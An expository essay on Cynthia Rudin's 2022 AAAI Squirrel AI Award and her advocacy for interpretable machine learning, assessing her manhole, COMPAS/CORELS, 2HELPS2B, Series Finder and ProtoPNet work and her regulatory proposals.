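# Cynthia Rudin's AAAI Squirrel AI Award and her public case for interpretable AI

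## How Rudin came to oppose black box models, up to 2021

Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University. She won the 2022 Squirrel AI Award, a million-dollar prize from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), for her work on predictive models that people can understand and her public advocacy for them.

A predictive model is a formula that turns facts about a case into a forecast. In machine learning, a computer derives the formula from past cases. Rudin objects to black box models, which she defined in *Opening the Black Box*, a 2019 Duke Engineering podcast, as formulas that are either too complicated for a person to understand or hidden by a company. A bank uses a black box if it scores loan applicants by combining the predictions of a thousand decision trees, or if it buys scores from a vendor that keeps its formula secret, even if that formula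 is simple.

An interpretable model has a form so constrained that people can follow how it reaches each prediction. A very small example is the rule "Refuse the loan if the applicant has missed four payments." A post-hoc explanation is a simpler account added after a black box has made its prediction. For example, one program refuses the loan, and another then identifies late payments as the probable reason.

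Rudin's case rests mostly on tabular data, which fit in a spreadsheet where each column has its own meaning, such as an applicant's age, income or number of missed payments. Raw data are images, sound or text, where a single element, such as one pixel in a photograph, means little alone. She granted that only neural networks worked for raw data at the time, according to AIhub's *#AAAI2022 invited talk* (2022), a report of her award lecture.

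She also limits her objection to high-stakes decisions, meaning those that deeply affect someone's life, such as bail, a diagnosis or a home loan. Machine learning developed on problems like handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a mistake does little harm. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, warns against using the same approach where even one false negative may be too many. One of its examples is the air quality reading that Google displayed during the 2018 California wildfires, which came from an outside company's proprietary model. On the podcast, Rudin recalled that the reading was good while ash covered people's cars.

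### The manholes of New York

Rudin traces her views to a project for Con Edison, New York City's power company. In the late 1990s, the company's staff suspected that their old records could predict failures in the grid. They began testing the idea with Columbia University in 2004, and Rudin joined the work there. One task concerned manholes. The insulation on the low-voltage cables under the streets decays over months or years, and when it fails, a manhole can smoke, catch fire or explode.

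*Machine Learning for the New York City Power Grid* (2012), by Rudin, Waltz and colleagues, describes messy records. Dispatchers had typed repair tickets in shorthand and written "service box" in at least 38 different ways. The list of cables came from the accounting department, and the first attempt to match it to the list of manholes linked only about half of the cables. Corrections raised that to about three quarters. The code for the type of trouble was also unreliable, because it disagreed with what experts concluded from reading the same tickets. The team instead inferred how serious an event was from the ticket's text, using its length, whether it contained a phrase like "smoking lightly", and whether it mentioned a cable size, which was a sign that a crew had replaced a cable.

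The model at the end of all this was simple. Each manhole received a score, which was a weighted sum of features describing its past events, its cables and its inspections, and the team ranked the manholes by score. An algorithm of Rudin's called the P-Norm Push chose the weights. It minimises

$$\sum_{k:\ \text{no event}}\Big(\sum_{i:\ \text{event}} e^{-[f(x_i)-f(x_k)]}\Big)^p$$

where $f(x)$ is the score of manhole $x$. The inner sum compares one harmless manhole with every manhole that had an event, and it grows when the harmless one scores too high. Raising that sum to a large power $p$ makes the harmless manholes near the top of the list dominate the total, so the algorithm works hardest on getting the top right. That suits a repair crew that will never reach the bottom.

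The team tested the ranking on the Bronx by predicting which manholes would have a serious event in 2009, using a database with no data from that year. Of the borough's 27,212 manholes, 18 had one. The top tenth of the list held eight of the 18, or 44%, and the top fifth held ten. A random list would have about two in its top tenth and would reach eight less than once in five thousand tries, so the ranking was clearly better than chance. The exact percentage is less reliable, since one manhole more or fewer in the top tenth would have made it 50% or 39%. In her award lecture, Rudin cited this result to claim that Con Edison could have cut manhole events by "up to 44%" by acting on the top tenth. That figure is an upper limit because it assumes that crews get to all 2,721 manholes and that every repair works.

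Rudin has given different accounts of how the team's methods performed. In the 2022 lecture, as AIhub reported it, the team tried methods from the most basic to the most powerful and found no difference in performance. In a 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that her first attempt with a black box was "a disaster" and led her to suggest repairs that made no sense. She said that after she switched to very simple models, accuracy was much better than had ever seemed likely with the black boxes.

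Rudin and colleagues wrote in the 2012 paper, consistent with the lecture, that the choice of algorithm was not the main reason for success. They wrote that any reasonable algorithm would perform well with well-constructed features, and that none would with bad ones. Rudin later reported that the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed version of the data, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought significant improvements.

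The lecture compares algorithms on the same data, while the interview compares an early black box on dirty data with a later simple model on data that engineers had helped to repair. Most of the gain in the interview's comparison probably came from the repairs. Rudin argues that the engineers could help only because they could read the model, and the 2012 paper gives good examples of errors that a readable model exposes. Manholes with many neutral (non-current-carrying) cables looked dangerous, but crews often added such cables after a serious event, so the cables were a result of past events rather than a sign of future ones. Elsewhere in the project, confusion over time zones gave some models perfect predictions, because the records dated the consequences of a failure before the failure itself.

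This is decent evidence that readable models help people fix data, but weaker evidence that black boxes are less accurate. To test that, a second team would have to work on a black box for just as long, with the same tickets and engineers.

### The case against explanations

By 2018 many researchers were working on post-hoc explanations of black box models, hoping to make the models acceptable in courts and hospitals. Rudin (2018) argued against this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2019.

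1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that tries to reproduce what the first one does.
2. If the second model matched the first completely, people could use the second alone and throw the black box away.
3. So if people still need the black box, the explanation must depart from it somewhere.
4. Someone who receives an explanation cannot know whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.
5. That person therefore cannot trust the explanation, and cannot trust the black box on the strength of it.

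The first three steps hold, provided "matched" means computing the same thing in the same way. The fourth is weaker. In Rudin's example, an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of the explanations are incorrect and nobody can tell which. But anyone with access to both models can run them on the same applicant and see whether the outputs agree. This check cannot show whether they agree for the same reason, and Rudin has a better argument on that point.

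Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. In the datasets Rudin has worked with, age and criminal history correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule like "this person will be arrested because they are black". That reason would be false, and a judge or defendant who read it would misunderstand what the first model had done.

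One objection is that a rough explanation can still be useful, and an example in the article supports this. Researchers found that a neural network for chest X-rays was picking up the word "portable" on the image, which refers to the type of X-ray machine and not to the patient's condition. Rudin remarked that nobody would have missed this with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". She therefore accepts that an imperfect explanation can reveal a model's faults.

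Rudin replies that researchers should call these approximations "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, because they describe how a model's outputs vary with its inputs and may have nothing to do with the calculation inside it. This is a sensible answer, and it concedes a good deal, since an auditor can still use approximations to study a model's behaviour over thousands of cases. It only rules out presenting an approximation to a particular defendant as the reason for the decision.

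A partial explanation can also be true. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can verify this counterfactual explanation by running the black box again with the smaller debt, so the argument that "explanations must be wrong" does not apply. Rudin objects instead that the explanation is not enough, because the bank does not know which change would be easiest for the applicant. An applicant might find it easier to earn more than to owe less. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network relied on. In her example, the map showing why a photograph might be a Siberian husky is nearly identical to the map showing why it might be a transverse flute.

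Her paper's title is thus stronger than her argument. Some explanations are false, some are true but too incomplete to act on, and some are good enough for their purpose. How much this counts against black boxes depends on whether there is a better alternative. Rudin held that in high-stakes work an interpretable model can generally match a black box's accuracy, and her standard example came from the criminal courts.

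### COMPAS and the three rules

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a proprietary tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Equivant, formerly Northpointe, sells it, and American courts and parole boards use it widely. It takes more than 130 inputs, many from a questionnaire with questions such as whether the person's mother was ever arrested.

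Glenn Rodriguez had a model record as an inmate at the Eastern Correctional Facility in upstate New York. The parole board denied him parole, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone ten years without a disciplinary action. According to Duke Engineering's retelling of an article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, Rodriguez compared his answers and results with other prisoners' and came to suspect that someone had entered question 19, on disciplinary history, incorrectly. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford, Rudin described a case matching this one and said the typing error had led to years of extra prison time.

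Rudin does not think Rodriguez's case is unusual. At an assumed error rate of 1% per entry, a form with 130 entries has roughly a 73% chance of containing at least one error, against about 9% for a form with nine. Openness does not prevent typing errors. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) note in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a paper from Rudin's team, that courts have also miscalculated the Arnold Foundation's public safety assessment, a fully published score with nine factors. Openness would still have given Rodriguez a way to show that the error mattered.

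Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, listed people whom COMPAS rated as low risk for violence despite their significant criminal histories. Such scores could come from typing errors or from a formula that gives past crimes little weight. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because the formula is secret. The formula may not be complicated. Based on the company's documentation, Rudin believes COMPAS would count as interpretable if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore much stronger evidence against secret models than against complex ones.

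The public dispute over COMPAS was about race. In 2016 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, accused the tool of bias against black defendants. Part of its evidence was a statistical model that reproduced COMPAS scores from age, criminal history and race. In that model, race still made a difference after accounting for the other two factors. Rudin regards this as a clear example of a misleading explanation. ProPublica's model was linear, so each extra year of age shifted the score by the same amount, but COMPAS does not appear to work that way. Suppose the real score drops steeply between 18 and 25 and then levels off. A straight line will set the youngest defendants' scores too low. If black defendants are younger on average, adding points for race can offset that error, even though COMPAS never uses race.

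That is a fair criticism of the linear model, but it does not affect ProPublica's other finding, which did not rely on an explanation model. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones, and among those who did, it had more often failed to flag white defendants. Angelino and colleagues found the same gap in the same data. They suggest that it could arise from age and criminal history, since black defendants in the Florida records were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), another paper that Rudin co-wrote, is therefore too sweeping when it describes ProPublica's findings as "not validated", because the gap in errors is real and the dispute is over its cause and whether it amounts to bias.

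Rudin's team asked a different question: does anyone need COMPAS? Their algorithm, CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

$$\text{share of people misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.005, a rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people in each training set. The search is hard because the order of the rules matters, so the roughly 122 candidate conditions in the data can form some 1.8 million lists of three and more than 200 million lists of four. CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any continuation of an unfinished list could achieve. If that total is no lower than that of the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. When nothing remains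 to search, the best list found is provably optimal for the training data.

One of the lists that it found, for predicting a new charge within two years, reads:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

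Suppose a 22-year-old woman with two prior offences is a defendant. The first rule does not apply to her, but the second does, so the prediction is yes. Her lawyer can see why, check both facts against the court file, and point out that the prediction would be no if she were 24 with the same record.

The data covered 6,907 people whom COMPAS had scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. The researchers split them into ten parts and tested each list on the part that CORELS had not learned from. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a medium or high score as a yes. The difference is well within the variation between the ten parts. Eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, were not better by a statistically significant margin, and a list restricted to age and prior offences was about as accurate.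 COMPAS showed no visible advantage from its more than 130 inputs, although the comparison favours CORELS in one way, because its rules came from Broward County records while COMPAS was a general design by experts.

Matching COMPAS does not take much accuracy, however. About 46% of these people were charged again, so always predicting no new charge would have been right 54% of the time. Both tools beat that by about 12 percentage points and are wrong for about one person in three. Both also wrongly flag black defendants much more often than white ones. The first rule predicts a new charge for every man aged 18 to 20, even if he has no earlier offence. Given these results, a judge could reasonably decline to use either tool.

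Angelino and colleagues write that it is unclear whether their rules are fair, that they do not advocate using these particular lists, and that the lists do not account for the different consequences of a wrong yes and a wrong no. They argue that people can debate the fairness of a published rule far more easily than that of a secret one. That is true, and it is a reason to prefer the three rules to COMPAS. But their experiment cannot show whether a court should use a prediction of this quality to decide who stays in jail.

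## The 2022 award and the work it honoured

AAAI, the main scientific society for AI, announced the prize in Beijing in 2019 together with Squirrel AI, a Chinese company that sells AI tutoring for schoolchildren. Squirrel AI conceived the prize and pays for it, but it covers AI in every sector. The first winner, in 2021, was Regina Barzilay of MIT, for her work on cancer diagnosis and drug discovery. AAAI named Rudin the second winner in October 2021 and presented the award at its conference in February 2022.

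The citation honours Rudin for her scientific work on interpretable AI systems in real use, her advocacy for such systems in sensitive areas like social justice and medical diagnosis, and her example to other researchers and practitioners. In AAAI's press release, Yolanda Gil, the awards committee chair, said that Rudin's work highlighted the importance of transparency in high-risk domains, and praised her "courage in tackling controversial issues". Rudin said on Kilgore's podcast *The new Nobel* (2021) that until the award she had not realised people were listening to her.

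### The "new Nobel"

Kingery's announcement for Duke was titled *Faculty Cynthia Rudin Wins $1 Million Artificial Intelligence Prize, A 'New Nobel'*. INFORMS, a professional society to which Rudin belongs, went further and called the award "Equivalent to the Nobel". The comparison rested on the prize money. Gil had said in 2019 that only world-renowned honours such as the Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest, paid a million dollars. But those awards owe their standing to decades of winners, and this one had only one winner before Rudin.

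The prize money fell from $1 million to $25,000 starting with the 2023 award. Squirrel AI still funds the prize, now called the *AI for Humanity Award*, and AAAI gives no reason for the cut on the award's page. The smaller sum leaves little basis for comparing the award to a Nobel Prize.

The later winners give a better idea of what the prize rewards. Tuomas Sandholm won in 2023 for his work on organ exchanges, and Milind Tambe in 2024 for applying AI to public safety, conservation and public health. Stuart Russell won in 2025 for his theory of provably beneficial AI and his part in creating the field of AI safety. Shakir Mohamed won in 2026 for helping communities around the world to debate and shape how people use AI. Although Russell's award was mainly for theory, AAAI generally looks for practical results and advises nominators to wait if a project has had limited impact so far. In its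 press release on Rudin's award, AAAI singled out two systems, one for hospitals and one for the police.

### 2HELPS2B

Critically ill patients often have seizures. UW School of Medicine and Public Health's *New clinical tool identifies patients likely to have seizures* reports that more than 75% of the time, doctors cannot detect them by watching the patient. They need an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Continuous EEG takes a lot of equipment and labour, so hospitals must decide whom to monitor and for how long.

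2HELPS2B is a scoring system for that decision, a small model that adds a few whole-number points and converts the total into a risk. Doctors can remember the items from its name.

| Part of name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A periodic or rhythmic pattern repeating more than twice a second (2 hertz) | 1 |
| E | Isolated epileptiform discharges (spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| L | Periodic discharges on one side of the brain or independently on both, or rhythmic slow waves on one side | 1 |
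| P | "Plus" features: extra rhythmic, fast or sharp activity on top of an L pattern | 1 |
| S | An earlier seizure, known or suspected | 1 |
| 2B | Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be short seizures | 2 |

For a total of $s$ points, the predicted risks match the formula

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,3-s}}$$

so three points mean an even chance of a seizure. The next table compares these predictions with what happened to patients in the original study and in a later validation.

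| Total points | Predicted risk | Original study | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

Suppose a woman is unconscious after a stroke, and her family thinks she had a seizure that morning, which counts for one point. During the first hour of EEG, sharp discharges recur once a second on the left side of her brain. This adds a point under L but none under 2H, because the pattern is too slow. Her total is two, her predicted risk is 27%, and the recommended monitoring is at least 24 hours. If a neurologist then decides that the morning's event was only a faint, anyone on the ward can redo the sum and get a total of one, which lowers her risk to 12% and the recommended monitoring to 12 hours.

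The original study, *Association of an Electroencephalography-Based Risk Score With Seizure Probability in Hospitalized Patients* (2017), by Struck, Ustun, Rudin and colleagues, used 5,427 EEG recordings from three American academic hospitals. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose the score's items and their points. Like CORELS, it balances a model's fit to past cases against its size, but it searches for whole-number points instead of rules. Rudin stressed in her award lecture that the search is hard even though the result is simple, because the algorithm has to find a set of items that work well together.

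Some of the same doctors, without Rudin, then tested the score on new patients. In *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020) reviewed the records of 2,111 adults who had had at least 12 hours of EEG at six hospitals, five in the United States and one in Belgium. During the EEG, 22% had a seizure. The typical gap between predicted and actual risk was 4.0 percentage points, up from 2.7 in the original data but within the researchers' target of five. A patient who had a seizure scored higher than one who did not about 80% of the time, almost the same as in the original data.

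That test calculated the score from the whole recording, which doctors do not have when they must decide how long to record. The researchers repeated it with only the first hour, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure by then. Later seizures occurred in 3.1% of patients who scored zero, 12.0% of those who scored one and 26.6% of those who scored two or more. About 40% of the patients scored zero, so a hospital could stop monitoring a large group after an hour if it accepted missing seizures in about three of every hundred of those patients. The evidence is limited because the researchers worked from old records, counted any finding that nobody had written down as absent, and drew nearly half of the patients from one hospital.

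This is still good evidence that the score works, and it held up well in new hospitals. The validation did not include a black box, so it cannot show whether one would do better. It also does not show that patients recover better. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures*, a 2022 review, reports that in a Swiss trial of 364 patients, continuous EEG found more abnormalities than two 20-minute recordings, but deaths after six months were similar in the two groups. The clearest benefit of 2HELPS2B so far is therefore that it can save monitoring time.

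In 2022, AIhub described the score as widely used. Doctors can now find it on MDCalc, a website of bedside calculators, with advice based on the 2020 validation. The score had usually been used with continuous monitoring, but Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, applied it to 670 routine EEGs from a Taiwanese intensive care unit. These are signs of real uptake, though they don't show how many hospitals use the score to make decisions.

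### Series Finder and Patternizr

The police project began in 2012, when two crime analysts in Cambridge, Massachusetts, approached MIT, where Rudin then worked. Analysts spent hours each day reading reports of break-ins and trying to remember similar ones, in order to spot a series by the same offender. Wang, Rudin and colleagues (2013), in *Learning to Detect Patterns of Crime*, presented an algorithm called Series Finder that does this automatically. It starts with a "seed" of a few break-ins that analysts believe belong together and compares them with others, usually from within a year. The similarity of crimes $i$ and $k$ is

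$$\gamma(i,k)=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_j \lambda_j\,\eta_j\,s_j(i,k)$$

Here $s_j$ measures how alike the two crimes are on one attribute, such as the time of day or the means of entry. The weight $\lambda_j$ reflects how much that attribute matters in crime series generally, and the algorithm learns it from past series. The weight $\eta_j$ reflects how consistent the crimes in this particular series are on that attribute, and $\Gamma$ keeps the total on a fixed scale. If a burglar always pries open front doors but strikes all over the city, the means of entry is weighted more heavily than location. Unusual matches also count for more, so two burglaries with the residents at home score as more alike than two in empty houses.

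Burglars also change their methods, for example by bringing a tool after forcing doors by hand. To allow for this, Series Finder does not simply average a new crime's similarity to all the crimes in the series. It uses

$$S=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\gamma(\text{new},i)^d\Big)^{1/d}$$

where $n$ is the number of crimes found so far. Suppose a new break-in has a similarity of 0.9 to one earlier crime and 0.1 to another. With $d=1$ the result is the plain average, 0.5, but with $d=10$ it is 0.84, so a close match to one crime is almost enough. The algorithm adds the best candidate, recalculates the weights and repeats until the series is no longer cohesive enough.

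The team had records of 4,855 break-ins from 1997 to 2006, including 51 series that analysts had identified. It trained Series Finder on two thirds of the series and tested it on the other 16, where it outperformed six versions of two standard methods. But those methods used weights suggested by the police, while Series Finder learned its own from data, so some of its advantage may come from the learned weights rather than from how it builds a series.

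Analysts also reviewed the algorithm's output for nine series. Beyond the seed crimes, it had proposed 67 crimes, and the analysts accepted 61, including nine they had not previously linked to the series. They also agreed that they had wrongly included eight crimes that it left out, though it left out three that did belong. These are useful results for an assistant, but the algorithm had already been trained on all of these series, and the analysts' judgment was the only check on its accuracy. Duke Today's *Cynthia Rudin* (2016) reports a later blind test in which the algorithm found a series that had taken analysts six months to find.

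AAAI's press release says that this program "eventually became the basis" of the New York Police Department's Patternizr tool. In Analytics India Magazine's *Interview with Cynthia Rudin*, Rudin said that the department picked up the code from her website and turned it into Patternizr. *Unlocking New York City Crime Insights using Relational Database Embeddings* (2020), a paper by outside researchers, also describes Patternizr as designed around Series Finder.

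The developers' own account, Chohlas-Wood and Levine's *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns* (2019), supports part of this. They took several of their similarity measures from the Cambridge paper, and they thank Rudin and Wang, but they dropped the two sets of weights and the step-by-step growth of a series. Patternizr compares one crime with every other and scores each pair with a random forest, which combines the votes of up to 220 decision trees. According to Campus Safety Magazine's *NYPD Develops Algorithm to Help Spot Crime Patterns*, the developers also drew inspiration from a team at New York University. Series Finder contributed important parts of Patternizr, but calling it "the basis" overstates its role.

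The difference matters for Rudin's argument because a random forest of that size is a black box by her own definition. In the same press release, Jun Yang, who chaired Duke's computer science department, said interpretability had been crucial in getting her models adopted, but the New York police adopted some of her ideas and replaced the interpretable part.

Patternizr leaves the decision to analysts, who get a ranked list of possible matches and can read any two reports side by side. In tests on 150 known series for each type of crime, the tool put at least one true match in its top ten for 82% of burglary series, 78% of robbery series and 76% of grand larceny series. By mid-2018, staff were running about 400 crimes a week through it. In one case, an analyst looked up a robbery by a man who had stolen power drills and attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. The tool found a robbery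 in a distant precinct that also involved a drill and a needle, and the police arrested a man who later pleaded guilty.

Critics of predictive policing worry that such tools will affect some racial groups more than others because they learn from past police work. Chohlas-Wood and Levine trained Patternizr on crime series that police had identified and on cases where police had arrested one person for several crimes within two days. If officers had watched some groups more closely, these examples would reflect it. Chohlas-Wood and Levine reply that they withheld suspects' race and gender from the model, made location too coarse to stand in for race, and required several levels of human review. They also checked millions of pairs of crimes and found that Patternizr did not recommend suspects of any race more often than random pairing would.

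These precautions are sensible, but the last check cannot show that the police records are fair. Its random pairs come from those same records, so it can show only that the tool adds no further skew. The department also began using Patternizr in December 2016 but did not disclose it until March 2019, so outsiders could not examine it for more than two years.

Series Finder had fewer protections, since its data included descriptions of suspects. In one series from 2004, it correctly left out a break-in with a black suspect, so the only remaining description was of a white man. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the wrong description could have misled the police. They are right, but a tool with access to such descriptions could also make the opposite mistake. Discussing her models for predicting reoffending in 2016, Rudin remarked that "computers do not have the same biases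 that humans do". Computers don't have the memory biases of a tired analyst, but a model can still learn biases from the records people give it.

### The award lecture

Rudin gave her award lecture on 24 February 2022. In its abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), she wrote that interpretable models had been the key to helping power engineers, doctors and police detectives. According to AIhub, she blamed part of the field's trouble on the kind of problems researchers had usually studied. They took clean data from a public repository and worked on questions where little depended on the answer. In that setting, it is reasonable to try several algorithms and keep the most accurate. A parole board's data come from forms that people fill in by hand, and Rudin again gave typing errors as an example of what can go wrong. Researchers who have only worked with clean data have had little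 reason to build models that would expose such errors.

She also described tabular and raw data as two different worlds. With tabular data, she said, all methods perform about equally well, including very small models. This is probably because a spreadsheet's columns are ready to combine, while an image model must first build edges, shapes and objects from the pixels, as the layers of a neural network do.

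2HELPS2B shows why this distinction matters. An EEG is raw data, but the score is not calculated from it directly. A trained reader looks through hours of traces and records whether each of five features is present. The sixth item, an earlier seizure, comes from the patient's history. The model can be so simple because a person has already done the difficult work of recognising the features. That suits a hospital with specialists on hand, but the score's success is no evidence that a small model could read the EEG itself. Rudin's approach to raw data is to make the neural networks themselves interpretable, and she told Analytics India Magazine that her team had done this without losing accuracy.

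She ended by asking the AI community to accept applied work more readily, and suggested that major conferences start with tracks devoted to it. According to AAAI's press release, reviewers had not known what to do with her own early papers. Work that neither proved theorems nor claimed a more accurate algorithm was still often harder to publish, the release says, though journals and conferences had by then created categories for interpretable and applied research. AAAI also has a separate conference for deployed applications, where it has honoured a speaker since 2003. Rudin wanted applied papers in the main conferences too, where more people designing new algorithms would read them.

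## Her call for regulation after ChatGPT, from 2023

Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Rudin had mostly warned about models that score people, such as defendants and patients. In *How dangerous is AI?*, a 2023 op-ed in The Hill, she wrote that she had always felt AI's worst feature was its role in spreading lies. She argued that recommendation algorithms had already amplified falsehoods about the Rohingya in Myanmar, vaccines and the 2020 US election, and that programs that generate realistic text and images would make this much worse. She compared the technology to "a runaway train that we're chasing on foot". In Duke Today's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Boom a 'Runaway Train'?*, she complained that the United States had federal commissions for many things but none for AI. Her worst fear was that misinformation would lead to a war.

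The op-ed proposed requiring training and a licence for anyone who develops or uses facial recognition, making social media companies responsible for what they publish, and letting users move their data to a competitor. She also supported a federal agency for AI. The op-ed repeated her earlier demand for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions, but most of its other proposals have little to do with interpretability. Understanding the network that made a fake photograph, for example, does not reduce the harm the photograph does.

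In the Quanta Magazine interview *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI’s Black Boxes*, Rudin said that interpretable models are harder to train and that the effort is "not really worth it" for low-stakes uses like advertising. Later in the interview, she said ChatGPT had changed her mind. She argued that large language and image models are harder to control if nobody understands them, which makes them more likely to help spread dangerous misinformation. Interpretability now seemed necessary to her even for low-stakes decisions.

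This is a reasonable argument about companies that want their chatbots to behave well, but it does not help against a propagandist, who would welcome a model that is easy to control. She also had a method to offer only for images, not for language models. In an undated interview with the news outlet Gulan, she said that researchers don't even have a definition of interpretability for systems like ChatGPT.

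### ProtoPNet

Rudin gave the US Senate the example of ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". In *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), she and her co-authors trained it to recognise 200 bird species. It classifies a photograph in four steps.

1. An ordinary image network converts the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and describes each patch with a list of at least 128 numbers.
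2. The model compares every patch with 2,000 stored examples called prototypes, ten for each species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow.
3. For each prototype, the model keeps only the score of the most similar patch.
4. It multiplies these scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

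The similarity score is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two lists of numbers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and a squared distance of 0.02 gives about 3.9. In one example from the paper, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. A user can look at the matching patches and see where the points came from.

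During training, the network learns to place patches close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. The training program then replaces each prototype with the nearest real patch from a photograph of the same species. Unlike a post-hoc explanation, ProtoPNet therefore shows the user an example that the model used in its calculation.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard image networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, using photographs cropped to the bird.

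| Underlying network | Ordinary accuracy | ProtoPNet accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet gained accuracy on the two weakest networks and lost some on the other four. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of the best black box in the comparison, but the combined model has three times as many prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, a combined model reached 80.8%, while the best competitor reached 86.5%. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that her team's image models had lost no accuracy against the field's benchmarks, and she told the Senate that interpretable networks were as accurate as black boxes in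 computer vision. The bird results support the weaker claim that the loss is usually small.

A more serious problem is that people can check only the last part of the calculation, the sum. The distances come from a neural network that nobody can follow, and two patches that the network places close together may not look alike to a person.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed this in two ways in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They first changed some pixels of a bird photograph too slightly for people to notice. ProtoPNet still named the right species, but it now matched the prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach, with a very high score. That failure requires deliberate tampering. The second is more worrying because it could happen by accident. They trained ProtoPNet on a set of photographs in which those of half the species had been heavily JPEG-compressed, as might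 happen if a hospital merged images from two sources. When they then showed it uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked almost the same to people. The network had learned to rely on traces of compression, and the prototypes it displayed gave no sign of this.

Rudin had said that in an interpretable model nobody would miss a fault like the X-ray network's reliance on the word "portable", but a person looking at ProtoPNet's matches could easily miss this one.

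In *HIVE* (2021), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate how similar ProtoPNet's matching patches looked. The ratings had no significant relationship with the model's own scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable at putting a number on a vague idea like similarity, and that the study hid the model's scores from participants. These objections to the test are fair, but they do not answer Hoffmann and colleagues, who did not rely on ratings.

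Researchers have proposed fixes. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on altered images makes ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for explaining the prototypes after training, which amounts to adding a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed not to need one. Rudin's team is still working on how such networks should measure similarity, and her Pratt School of Engineering page, *Cynthia D. Rudin*, lists a 2026 paper on the subject. ProtoPNet is more transparent than an ordinary network but much less so than a scoring system like 2HELPS2B, though Rudin calls both ProtoPNet and 2HELPS2B "interpretable."

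### The rule she proposed to the Senate

In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forum. WRAL TechWire reported that Rudin spoke at the session on transparency and copyright, and that Schumer published the participants' written statements. In hers, *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she proposed banning black box models from high-stakes decisions "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed for this task".

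The rule would apply to tabular data with uncertain outcomes. It would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. Rudin allowed exceptions where the model is 100% accurate or where people can easily check the result. She recommended interpretable networks for raw data but did not propose requiring them.

She also asked for government certification of anyone with access to a large biometric dataset, and for public testing of high-stakes algorithms. She cited software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixed DNA samples. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns about accuracy emerged, and the software eventually went out of use. This case is a good argument for disclosure and testing, but it does not show that the software needed to be simple.

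Bail scores are the clearest case for her rule. It would bar a court in Broward County from using COMPAS while the formula stayed secret, because the three-rule list matched COMPAS's accuracy there. But her rule sets no minimum accuracy, so the court could comply by replacing COMPAS with the list, despite the list's high error rate.

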